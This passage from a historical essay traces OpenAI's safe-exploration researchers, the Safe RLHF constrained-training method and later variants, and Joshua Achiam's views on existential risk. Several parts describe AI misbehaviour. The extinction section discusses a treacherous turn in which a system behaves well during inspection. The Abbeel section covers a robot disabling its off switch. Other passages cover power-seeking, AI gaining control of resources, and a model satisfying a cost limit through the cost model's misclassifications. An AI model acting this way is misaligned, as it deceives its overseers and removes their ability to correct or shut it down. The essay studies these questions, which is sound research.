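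Achiam relied on his own experience, not a survey, as evidence of what AI safety researchers knew. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe had made a related complaint in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. The reference list of *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dates that paper to a 2020 workshop, before Achiam finished his thesis. Achiam praised a different 2020 paper by Raji and others as a step toward connecting research with practice.

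### What went wrong in real accidents

Raji and Dobbe compared safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight with real-world events. Their example for safe exploration was companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to collect data. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

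Uber's managers could already monitor its operators by reviewing their behavior afterwards, but investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the managers "rarely did so" and blamed the company's inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the Autopilot system at any time, but the investigators found that he relied on it too much and did not understand its limits.

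The example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations. This supports Achiam's point that a better learning algorithm cannot make up for missing medical data.

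Raji and Dobbe concluded that AI safety researchers focus too much on what developers control, such as the reward function and the training environment. They also wanted the people affected by a system to help decide its safety requirements. This criticism applies to both sides of the argument at OpenAI, since neither a cost limit nor a reward model would have made Uber's managers check on their operators.

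The driving cases, however, do not fit the problem of safe exploration well. That problem arises when an RL agent tries something harmful in order to learn from it, and there is no sign that either car was doing that. The cases are better evidence about how companies use unfinished systems than about how such systems should learn.

### Can anyone list the hazards in advance?

The main objection to relying on established practice is that it works best when engineers can foresee what might go wrong. *Concrete Problems* had made this point about hand-coded safeguards, and Bostrom had doubted that anyone could write a complete list of rules for a superintelligent system. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review* reports a stronger version from the traditional argument for AI risk, which holds that systems that pursue goals very effectively will produce outcomes too extreme for "normal engineering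 efforts" to handle.

Two features of that scenario are hard to fit into a hazard analysis. One is the treacherous turn, because a system with bad goals might behave well during every inspection. The other is human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure and revise the safety standards, as aerospace engineers did after crashes that killed hundreds of people.

Still, safety engineers do more than list hazards. They also use independent reviews and pay attention to how the people around a system behave, which can help even when the exact failure is a surprise. Achiam also claimed only that it was a mistake to ignore the old methods, not that they were enough. His case is strong for medical advice or warehouse robots and weaker for a superintelligent system, and much of the disagreement is about which kind of system people have in mind.

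The argument continued into 2025. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes two definitions of the field, one as work aimed at preventing harm from AI and the other as a branch of safety engineering. Much technical work fits both, but the second excludes some projects that the first includes. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety. Dobbe had trained in control engineering and finished a doctorate in Achiam's department at Berkeley in 2018, so he came from much the same background as Achiam.

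### Safe RLHF

Language models provided the first substantial test of the 2019 conjectures. RLHF had usually combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward, although the two often conflict. For example, a model that refuses every question is harmless but unhelpful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University trained a separate cost model for harmfulness and limited its average output.

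Seventy annotators, selected from about 200 candidates, first labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. The annotators then ranked responses to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

One example in the paper is a question about how to become a serial killer. One response answers in detail, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The detailed answer should rank higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

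The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings by the 2017 formula. The cost model uses the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. If C₁ is its cost for the detailed answer and C₂ its cost for the refusal, the loss for this pair is:

loss = −ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(C₁) − ln σ(−C₂)

Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The first term is small if the model gives the detailed answer a higher cost than the refusal. The other two are small if harmful responses have costs above zero and harmless ones have costs below zero. If the detailed answer has a cost of 2 and the refusal has a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the loss to 4.07, because the refusal now counts as harmful. The safety labels are needed to set the zero point because comparisons depend only on the difference between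 costs.

Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. RL cannot easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

maximize the average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The setting d is a safety margin. They enforce the limit with a Lagrangian method, which updates the penalty λ by this rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

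The setting α controls how fast λ changes. If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, an average 2 over the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average 2 under the limit lowers it to 0.82. Because the rule changes the logarithm of λ, λ can approach zero but never reach it. The program also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so a large penalty shifts the balance toward safety without making the updates larger.

A limit on average cost has the same weakness for language models as for robots. Suppose 90 responses out of 100 are very safe, with a cost of −2 each, and ten are very harmful, with a cost of 10 each. The average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its responses are very harmful.

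### How the conjectures fared

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it in three rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the model with difficult questions and added the successful attacks to its training. Annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test questions harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's.

The final model was also more helpful. When human judges compared it directly with the original, its Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer it about 89% and 80% of the time, respectively.

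These results confirm that a network can learn a usable cost function from people. They show less clearly how much of the improvement came from the constraint, because the extra rounds and added attacks would probably have helped ordinary RLHF too. Two narrower comparisons provide evidence on that question.

For the first comparison, annotators gave a single overall preference between responses from the first round. They agreed 61.65% of the time, compared with 69% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The model trained on overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. This supports the conjecture that separating "do" from "don't" makes learning easier. However, Safe RLHF also had the safety labels and two rankings instead of one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra information.

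Early discussions suggested that annotators might find the "artificially decoupled" questions about helpfulness and safety hard to understand, so the researchers wrote two guides for them. Still, *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, had found no significant correlation between helpfulness scores and whether a response was safe. *Safe RLHF* follows that paper's labelling method. The finding implies that a model of helpfulness alone would be a poor guide to safety.

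The second comparison replaced the adjustable penalty with seven fixed ones, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest two and the highest three improved one quality but worsened the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the results, still rated them below Safe RLHF. Ray and colleagues had predicted this pattern, though the test used one small model and one dataset.

The conjecture about transfer remained open. The test questions covered the same 14 categories as the training data, and each called for a single response. The tests therefore did not show whether the cost model would help an assistant in a long conversation, where harm can build up over several innocent-looking answers. Dai and colleagues listed longer conversations as future work.

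The original critique still applied in a new form. People had to write the 14 categories of harm, including "Controversial Topics, Politics", even though nobody had to write a formula for harm. The researchers accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample, so the cost model learned their view of harm as well as the annotators'. The cost model from the third round also gave the wrong label, safe or unsafe, to about 14% of test responses. A language model can meet its limit by producing responses that the cost model wrongly classifies as safe, much as the warehouse robot used its parcel.

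### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly accepted the separation of rewards and costs and looked for better ways to enforce the limit. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) again found that separate preferences worked better than a single one, but it uses the same method as Safe RLHF, so it is not a very independent test.

Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), by Chittepu and colleagues, adds one by using the Seldonian framework, which requires an algorithm to establish with high confidence that its result is safe. Whether a model passes depends partly on the size of the test. Suppose the limit is 3% and 2% of the responses in a test are harmful. If the test has 1,000 responses, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 2.7%,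 so the model passes. With 100 responses, the bound is about 4.3%, so it fails. The guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so if the cost model scores some kind of harm wrongly, more tests with the same cost model will not reveal the error.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other changes. RAD, a 2026 method also by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. This can rule out a model that makes up for a few terrible responses with many very safe ones. SafeDPO, from 2025, trains directly on people's choices instead of using RL, as Direct Preference Optimization does for ordinary preferences.

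*Safe Inference-Time Alignment* leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing. The limit on cost, previously part of training, becomes a setting in the finished product. A developer could tighten it for a children's service without training a new model, though whoever controls the setting could presumably loosen it too.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty, according to its full title. A fixed penalty can work if it applies only to cost above the limit. For the robot with the fast and slow routes, any such penalty greater than 0.8 gives the right policy, whereas a penalty on all cost never reliably does. The designer then needs a penalty that is large enough, which is easier to find than one that is exactly right. This kind of penalty still doesn't ensure safe behavior during training, which was Ray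 and colleagues' other objection to fixed penalties.

By August 2026, Safe RLHF had become a standard test problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a more general algorithm on it, using the reward and cost models that the Peking group had released. The paper reused a learned cost function with a new training algorithm, but on the same task the function was trained for.

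### How much came from OpenAI

*Safe RLHF* does not cite CPO or Safety Gym. For constrained RL, it cites Altman's book and a paper by Yinlam Chow and others. It also builds on OpenAI's work on preferences, citing the 2017 paper and following the training procedure that OpenAI had used to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Alex Ray, a lead author of Safety Gym, was one of many co-authors on the later OpenAI paper that described this procedure.

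Safe RLHF also has a less visible link to Safety Gym. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies the Safe RLHF algorithm as PPO-Lagrangian and cites Ray and colleagues for it. *BeaverTails* uses the same name for its method. Jiaming Ji, one of the four equal first authors of *Safe RLHF*, also led the work on Safety-Gymnasium, a rebuilt version of OpenAI's benchmark. The Peking group therefore knew the OpenAI work well and used one of the algorithms OpenAI had tested.

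It is harder to show that the 2019 argument about "do"s and "don't"s influenced Dai and colleagues. They say they separated helpfulness from harmlessness because the two conflict, as researchers at Anthropic had already described, and they could have reached the same design without reading the reply to critics in the Safety Gym paper. The papers of 2025 and 2026 build on Safe RLHF, so any influence from OpenAI's work on constraints reached them largely through the Peking University group.

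## 2018 to 2026: what the safe exploration researchers said about existential risk

Joshua Achiam, a safe exploration researcher, came to OpenAI in 2017 from a project on keeping robots from hurting people. In March 2021 he wrote, "I consider myself one of the x-risk [existential risk] people", in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz included in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024). The post suggests that Achiam had come to share his alignment colleagues' fears, but it doesn't show when he started to worry, what persuaded him or whether the worry changed his work.

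To conclude that someone adopted this motive while on the team, we would want a statement from them, made after they joined, that they worked on safety partly to prevent extinction or a comparable catastrophe. We would also want some sign that they did not have this motive before. Changing their research for that reason would be stronger evidence than a statement, because it is harder to give up a successful line of research than to say that extinction would be bad.

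Colleagues such as Christiano might have persuaded a newcomer to worry about powerful AI, or the newcomer might have already worried about it for years and joined OpenAI for that reason. Reliable dates for when the worry began would distinguish the two. A researcher might also have merely picked up the vocabulary of a company whose mission is about AGI. Objections to the company's own plans would be the best evidence against that, since a researcher wouldn't learn those from its announcements.

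### How Achiam came to AI safety

Achiam described his path into AI at a public event in February 2026 (transcript in OpenAI's *Event Replay*, 2026). He had wanted to help people travel faster than light, so he studied physics and aerospace engineering. By about 2013, when he was applying to graduate school, he had decided that AI might help with the problems he cared about and would have broader uses than five years of pure mathematics. He took up RL at Berkeley, just as deep learning was starting to work. He said that anyone who thinks hard about AI, and believes that very general AI is possible soon, can't help noticing that the risks are substantial. He said he spent "progressively more time" on AI safety, and then mentioned his internship at OpenAI.

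If he told the story in the order it happened, he was already worried when OpenAI recruited him. But he did not say when the worry began, and he spoke of risks in general, without mentioning extinction. He was also recalling this more than eight years later, at an event run by his employer.

Achiam's 2021 thesis shows that he was used to thinking about human survival. In the introduction, he illustrates the dangers of exploration with space travel. He writes that an asteroid could wipe out humanity as long as everyone lives on one planet, so people must become a spacefaring species even though space is hostile. The argument is about existential risk, though not from AI, and it fits his early interest in space. Alignment researchers may not have needed to teach him to care about extinction in general. But he wrote the passage after more than three years at OpenAI, so it doesn't prove what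 he thought before he arrived.

The acknowledgements in Achiam's thesis offer some support for both persuasion and recruitment. He thanks Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell among his friends and colleagues at Berkeley. Both worked on alignment there, so he could have heard the arguments without going to OpenAI. He also thanks Christiano, Irving, Leike and Askell among the people at OpenAI who taught him something or inspired him to focus on "real problems of consequence", but that list has 22 names, and he writes that a full list would include more than half the company. It also includes Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical systems, the field from which Achiam takes the ordinary engineering methods he recommends at the end.

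### The argument with Elon Musk

The earliest dated sign that Achiam worried about AGI comes from February 2018, about two months after he became a full-time employee. Elon Musk was leaving OpenAI's board and explained why at a meeting of nearly all the staff, about 50 or 60 people. In May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit against the company, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported Achiam's testimony about the meeting. According to Achiam, Musk said Tesla would expand its AI work and hire from the same pool of engineers, creating a conflict of interest. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress toward overtaking DeepMind and wanted to work separately so he could move faster.

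Several safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to build AGI, and Achiam joined in. He testified that he called a race an "unsafe proposition" because people knew so little about AGI that it would be reckless to build it without first making sure it was safe. By his account, Musk then "snapped and called me a jackass".

The American Bazaar reports from the same testimony that Musk wanted to hurry because he feared another company might build AGI first and misuse it. So the two men may have disagreed less about whether AGI was dangerous than about whether racing to build it would make it more dangerous.

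Reports of Musk's response to the accusation differ. According to Lopatto and Field, he denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have told someone not to be one. WIRED's *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* quotes him as saying "it's possible" that he used the word with an employee at some point, without meaning to offend. He does not deny in either report that Achiam objected to his plan.

At the next staff meeting, Amodei and another colleague, David Luan, gave Achiam a small golden statue of a donkey's back half, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". WIRED reports that Altman discussed the statue with *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023, the year before Musk first sued, so some evidence for the story is older than the lawsuit.

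Achiam had reasons to favor OpenAI. He still worked for the company, which called him to support its case, and he testified that he had sold at least $10 million of its shares and still owned tens of millions of dollars' worth. The trial was also a poor source for his views on extinction, because the judge had told both sides not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk planned to appeal. The claims, which concerned a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, did not depend on what Musk had called Achiam.

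If the testimony is accurate, Achiam challenged one of OpenAI's main donors over AGI within months of arriving, and two months before the Charter warned of the same kind of race. He testified that the plan had seemed reckless "based on our understanding at the time", which suggests that his colleagues agreed with him. They may have persuaded him in the preceding half year, or he may have arrived with the worry. It did not change his work. Over the next two years he produced a course on RL and a benchmark for safe exploration.

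Achiam later recalled that in 2019 he firmly opposed any plan to commercialize AI. He thought AGI should be developed through pure scientific research and needed extensive work to reduce its risks before anyone used it. In 2020 he told Altman in front of colleagues that releasing a product was a terrible idea. He is unlikely to have borrowed these objections from the company. By November 2023 he had changed his mind, because he thought public releases had taught researchers a great deal about safety and given everyone else a say. He wrote this in defense of Altman, whom the board had just fired, and disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI.

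### The statement of March 2021

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is very worried about extinction, collected Achiam's posts after getting his views wrong. A week earlier, he had described Achiam as lecturing effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) that the risk from misaligned AGI was not real. He apologized, searched for other statements and concluded that Achiam clearly did believe in the risk. Achiam checked a draft for major errors. The collection is still one critic's selection of short social media posts, so it is better evidence of what Achiam believed than of how much those beliefs mattered to him.

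Achiam's March 2021 post comes closest to the kind of statement we would want. In it, he called the risk real and counted himself among the people who worried about it. He agreed that most of them would reject his ideas about prevention. He believed "we'll get there" if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering fields, and he called rejecting those practices one of the dumbest mistakes such smart people had ever made.

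The post connects existential risk to the engineering argument in his thesis, which he finished the same spring. He seems to have thought that the methods he would have recommended for a factory were also right for preventing extinction. He did not say that the risk had led him to give up constraints or take up something else.

Mowshowitz agrees that ordinary safety practices are necessary and would be better than what AI companies do. He doesn't think they would be enough, unless they made a company realize that it has to stop. He writes that anyone who is very confident in these practices is not thinking clearly. Achiam had said the same of people with high estimates of the risk.

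### One in a million

In 2022 Achiam put the probability that everyone would be dead within ten years at one in a million. He said only that the probability over the next hundred years was much less than 100%. He also said that anyone who put the probability that AGI would "immediately and intentionally kill everyone" at 5–10% or more was not thinking clearly. In November 2022, he wrote that AGI could plausibly be catastrophic but that the dates and probabilities he was hearing were far removed from reality.

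Someone who believes the ten-year figure can still think the danger is worth working on. About 8 billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 8,000 lives, not counting future generations. Achiam also listed ways AGI could contribute to extinction without intending to. For example, people might ask a helpful, well-aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem, and the solution might allow somebody to build a superweapon. He thought most discussions overlooked the possibility that humanity would gradually change into something else.

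Mowshowitz points out that the ten-year figure covers only the case in which everyone is dead by 2032, and leaves out worlds where extinction has become unavoidable by then. Even for the narrower claim, he doesn't see how Achiam could be so sure of his reasoning. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Achiam is badly wrong about how AI will develop, and that in this case the ten-year risk is 1%. That possibility alone adds one in 100,000 to the total, ten times Achiam's figure. Mowshowitz is right, because a probability of one in a million requires near certainty about a technology that has surprised most of the people who build it.

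In later posts, Achiam criticized both sides of the debate. In April 2023 he wrote that existential risk was "real, even if unlikely", that AGI made several kinds of it more likely and that people should reduce it. He also thought Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" seemed true. It holds that continued technological progress will eventually make it easy to devastate civilization, unless societies become much better at preventing it. In March 2024 Achiam called total pessimism baseless but said unconcerned optimism was "jarring and indefensible". He evidently accepted part of the case in *Superintelligence*, but not the estimates that many people drew from it.

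### Achiam against Yudkowsky

In March 2023 Achiam objected that nobody had shown what both Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue, that almost any goal would lead a capable system to seek power. A robot whose goal is to deliver a parcel has a reason to stop people from switching it off, but a robot whose goal is to deliver it by a particular series of movements has no use for anything outside that series. Achiam argued that because every simple goal has a detailed version like this, we don't know whether goals that lead to power-seeking are common or vanishingly rare among all possible goals. If they are vanishingly rare, a slight error in a system's goals would almost never produce a dangerous one. He complained that people who worried about existential risk treated the opposite view as needing no proof.

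Mowshowitz accepts that a goal can specify the means of achieving it in any amount of detail, but he thinks it absurd that power-seeking would be so rare among the goals people would plausibly give an AI system. He notes that most people spend most of their lives on subgoals they would not otherwise want, and that existing models had already behaved this way when their goals gave them reason to. Counting possible goals also doesn't settle the question, because only the goals that training produces matter. AI companies are trying to build systems that work out for themselves how to do hard tasks, so those systems' goals will usually leave the means open. Achiam was right, though, that experiments are needed to determine how strong such drives are.

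The next month, Achiam argued that an AI system would not have to seize power because people would hand it over. Companies, he argued, wanted AI to make increasingly complex decisions with little supervision. A safety plan that relied on keeping power away from AI would therefore fail, and detailed rules for each kind of decision would be far more useful than looking for signs of power-seeking. He asked, for example, how to stop an AI system from making ruinous investments, and how to limit the resources it could spend on its own computing and retraining. In every field, he wrote, developers would have to build datasets, models of the process and "appropriate safety constraints on outcomes" to use in training. This closely resembles the approach of Safety Gym, except that the dangers include an AI system with too much power.

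Mowshowitz agrees that people will hand over power but thinks the remedy depends on narrow systems with well-defined jobs. Customers, however, want general agents that can take on vaguely described tasks. Joshua Browder, an entrepreneur, posted that he had given a system based on GPT-4 access to his bank account and email and was $217.85 better off so far. Achiam thought this showed people collaborating enthusiastically with AI, which made a fight between people and AI over resources unlikely. Mowshowitz saw in it how such a fight could start, with everyone sending out an agent to compete for money on their behalf. Achiam still considered accidents and human malice plausible causes of an existential catastrophe.

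Achiam also attacked Yudkowsky personally. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and said that governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centers. Achiam wrote that Yudkowsky was "going to get AI researchers murdered" and that nobody should take him seriously any longer. He also denied that Yudkowsky had founded the alignment field, because he thought Yudkowsky did not work in it. Richard Ngo, then a colleague at OpenAI, replied that calling for a treaty is no more a call for private violence than wanting the police to arrest criminals is. Ngo was right about the logic, but Achiam was partly concerned about how frightened readers might react.

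Achiam added that almost all of Yudkowsky's technical predictions had been wrong. Mowshowitz asked two chatbots about this claim, and both leaned towards "mostly true". That is weak evidence, because his prompt let the chatbots choose which predictions to grade.

Achiam usually criticized other alignment researchers as an engineer would, for lacking a clear specification. In December 2022 he wrote that almost none of them thought it important to write one. A year later, he was pleased that some had started. In July 2023 he complained that researchers who wanted AI to share human values had made little effort to understand what people value. He called the reply that survival came first the "ultimate cop out". In the same posts, he called alignment an important field and said that the existential risk from AGI was not negligible. Mowshowitz answers that researchers can find out whether an AI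 system can follow any chosen set of values without first settling what is valuable, and that people who survive and stay in control can decide the rest later.

In the posts, Achiam accepted that extinction was possible and that preventing it mattered, but he rejected many of the usual arguments about how it would happen and proposed remedies from safety engineering. The posts suggest that colleagues had not persuaded him of Yudkowsky's view of the danger, or even of the view common among alignment researchers.

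### From algorithms to the mission

Achiam's work eventually changed. At the OpenAI event, he said he had gradually realized that a better algorithm could not answer some safety questions, because society has to negotiate which risks are acceptable. In September 2024 Altman put him in charge of a new mission alignment team, whose job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Achiam said he had spent much of his time there on international security, how charities could use AI, and new kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks might miss.

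Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. He described the new job as thinking through how AI would affect social life, the economy, science and security, including what could go right. He said meeting everyone's basic material needs was "like the most important thing in the world to shoot for". Existential risk may have been one reason for his change of role, but he did not give it as the reason.

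In July 2026 Achiam announced that he would leave OpenAI on July 24. The Chinese-language report *OpenAI's chief futurist announces departure after less than half a year in the post* (Qin, 2026) summarizes his farewell post. Achiam said he had no particular reason for leaving. He said he had been thinking about it for a long time, and that he could serve the same mission outside a leading laboratory now that the whole world had glimpsed what AI could do. He ended the post with a dedication to safe AGI.

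Others saw Achiam's departure as a protest, or at least as a symptom of wider problems at OpenAI. Lü (2026), in a second Chinese report, *OpenAI's chief futurist announces departure as rift between commercialization and safety widens*, calls chief futurist a nominal post and says that Achiam had lost the power to review products before release. Lü gives no source for this, and Platformer describes the earlier team's job as promoting the mission, which would not obviously have included reviewing products. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam's exit among several from the company's safety and alignment teams, including those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, one of the 22 people thanked in the thesis. Several departures in one summer may have a common cause, but Achiam did not give a dispute over safety as a reason for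 leaving.

### Schulman, Abbeel and Ray

John Schulman, whose work on TRPO underlies CPO, was mainly an RL researcher, not a specialist in safe exploration. His interest in safety predated the team, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* in 2016. When he left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Of the people with roots in safe RL, he comes closest to having changed jobs out of concern about existential risk. But people who don't expect extinction also care about alignment, and he gave hands-on work as a second reason. He left Anthropic after about six months for Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's company.

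Pieter Abbeel, one of the founders of safe exploration, worked on alignment without leaving robotics. While he was at OpenAI, he and his Berkeley colleagues Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell wrote a paper about when a robot would let a person switch it off. MIRI had posed this problem in *Corrigibility*. A robot that is sure of its goal has a reason to disable the switch. If it is unsure what the person wants, it can learn from the person's decision to press the switch, and so do better by leaving the switch alone. Because Abbeel wrote the paper with Berkeley colleagues, it is not evidence that OpenAI's alignment researchers had influenced him.

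In 2017 he co-founded Covariant, which developed AI for warehouse robots, and in 2024 he moved to Amazon when it hired Covariant's founders. Neither move looks like a response to the danger of extinction. The paper on the off switch shows that he was interested in the problem, but not how likely he thought extinction was.

Alex Ray worked on both alignment and safe reinforcement learning, moving from the preference method to Safety Gym and then to training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Ray gives no personal reason for these moves in the papers on that work. The Safety Gym paper's remarks about alignment and AGI come from a joint reply to critics, so they don't show Ray's own motive.

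### Five others

For five more people who worked on CPO, Safety Gym or the PID method, the evidence consists of papers and credits.

| Researcher | Part in the work | What it shows about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| David Held | Co-wrote CPO at Berkeley | Nothing; the paper's concern is physical safety |
| Aviv Tamar | Co-wrote CPO at Berkeley; earlier work on avoiding rare bad outcomes | Nothing; the paper's concern is physical safety |
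| Adam Stooke | Safe Exploration team; first author of the PID paper | No personal statement |
| Ethan Knight | Safe Exploration team; research and testing for Safety Gym | No personal statement |
| Christy Dennison | Safe Exploration team; research and testing for Safety Gym | No personal statement |

Held and Tamar should not count as members of OpenAI's team. It is unclear how much Stooke, Knight and Dennison worried about extinction, if at all. Achiam writes in his thesis that he is proud of their work together, but he doesn't say why any of them did it.

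### How the team broke up

The original safety team broke up soon after Safety Gym. Irving left for DeepMind and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. The founders included Olah, Tom Brown and Jack Clark, and Askell soon joined them. Christiano left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

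Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021 and became one of the leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He left for Anthropic in 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The researchers who had worked on constraints were less likely to end up at organizations devoted to AI safety. Held took a post at Carnegie Mellon University, Tamar took one at the Technion in Israel, and Stooke went to DeepMind.

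OpenAI's safety work kept growing after the team's founders left. Lopatto and Field report that Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's safety and security committee, testified in the Musk trial that about 200 people worked on safety there. The team had two people in mid-2017. In September 2026, Christiano returned as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.
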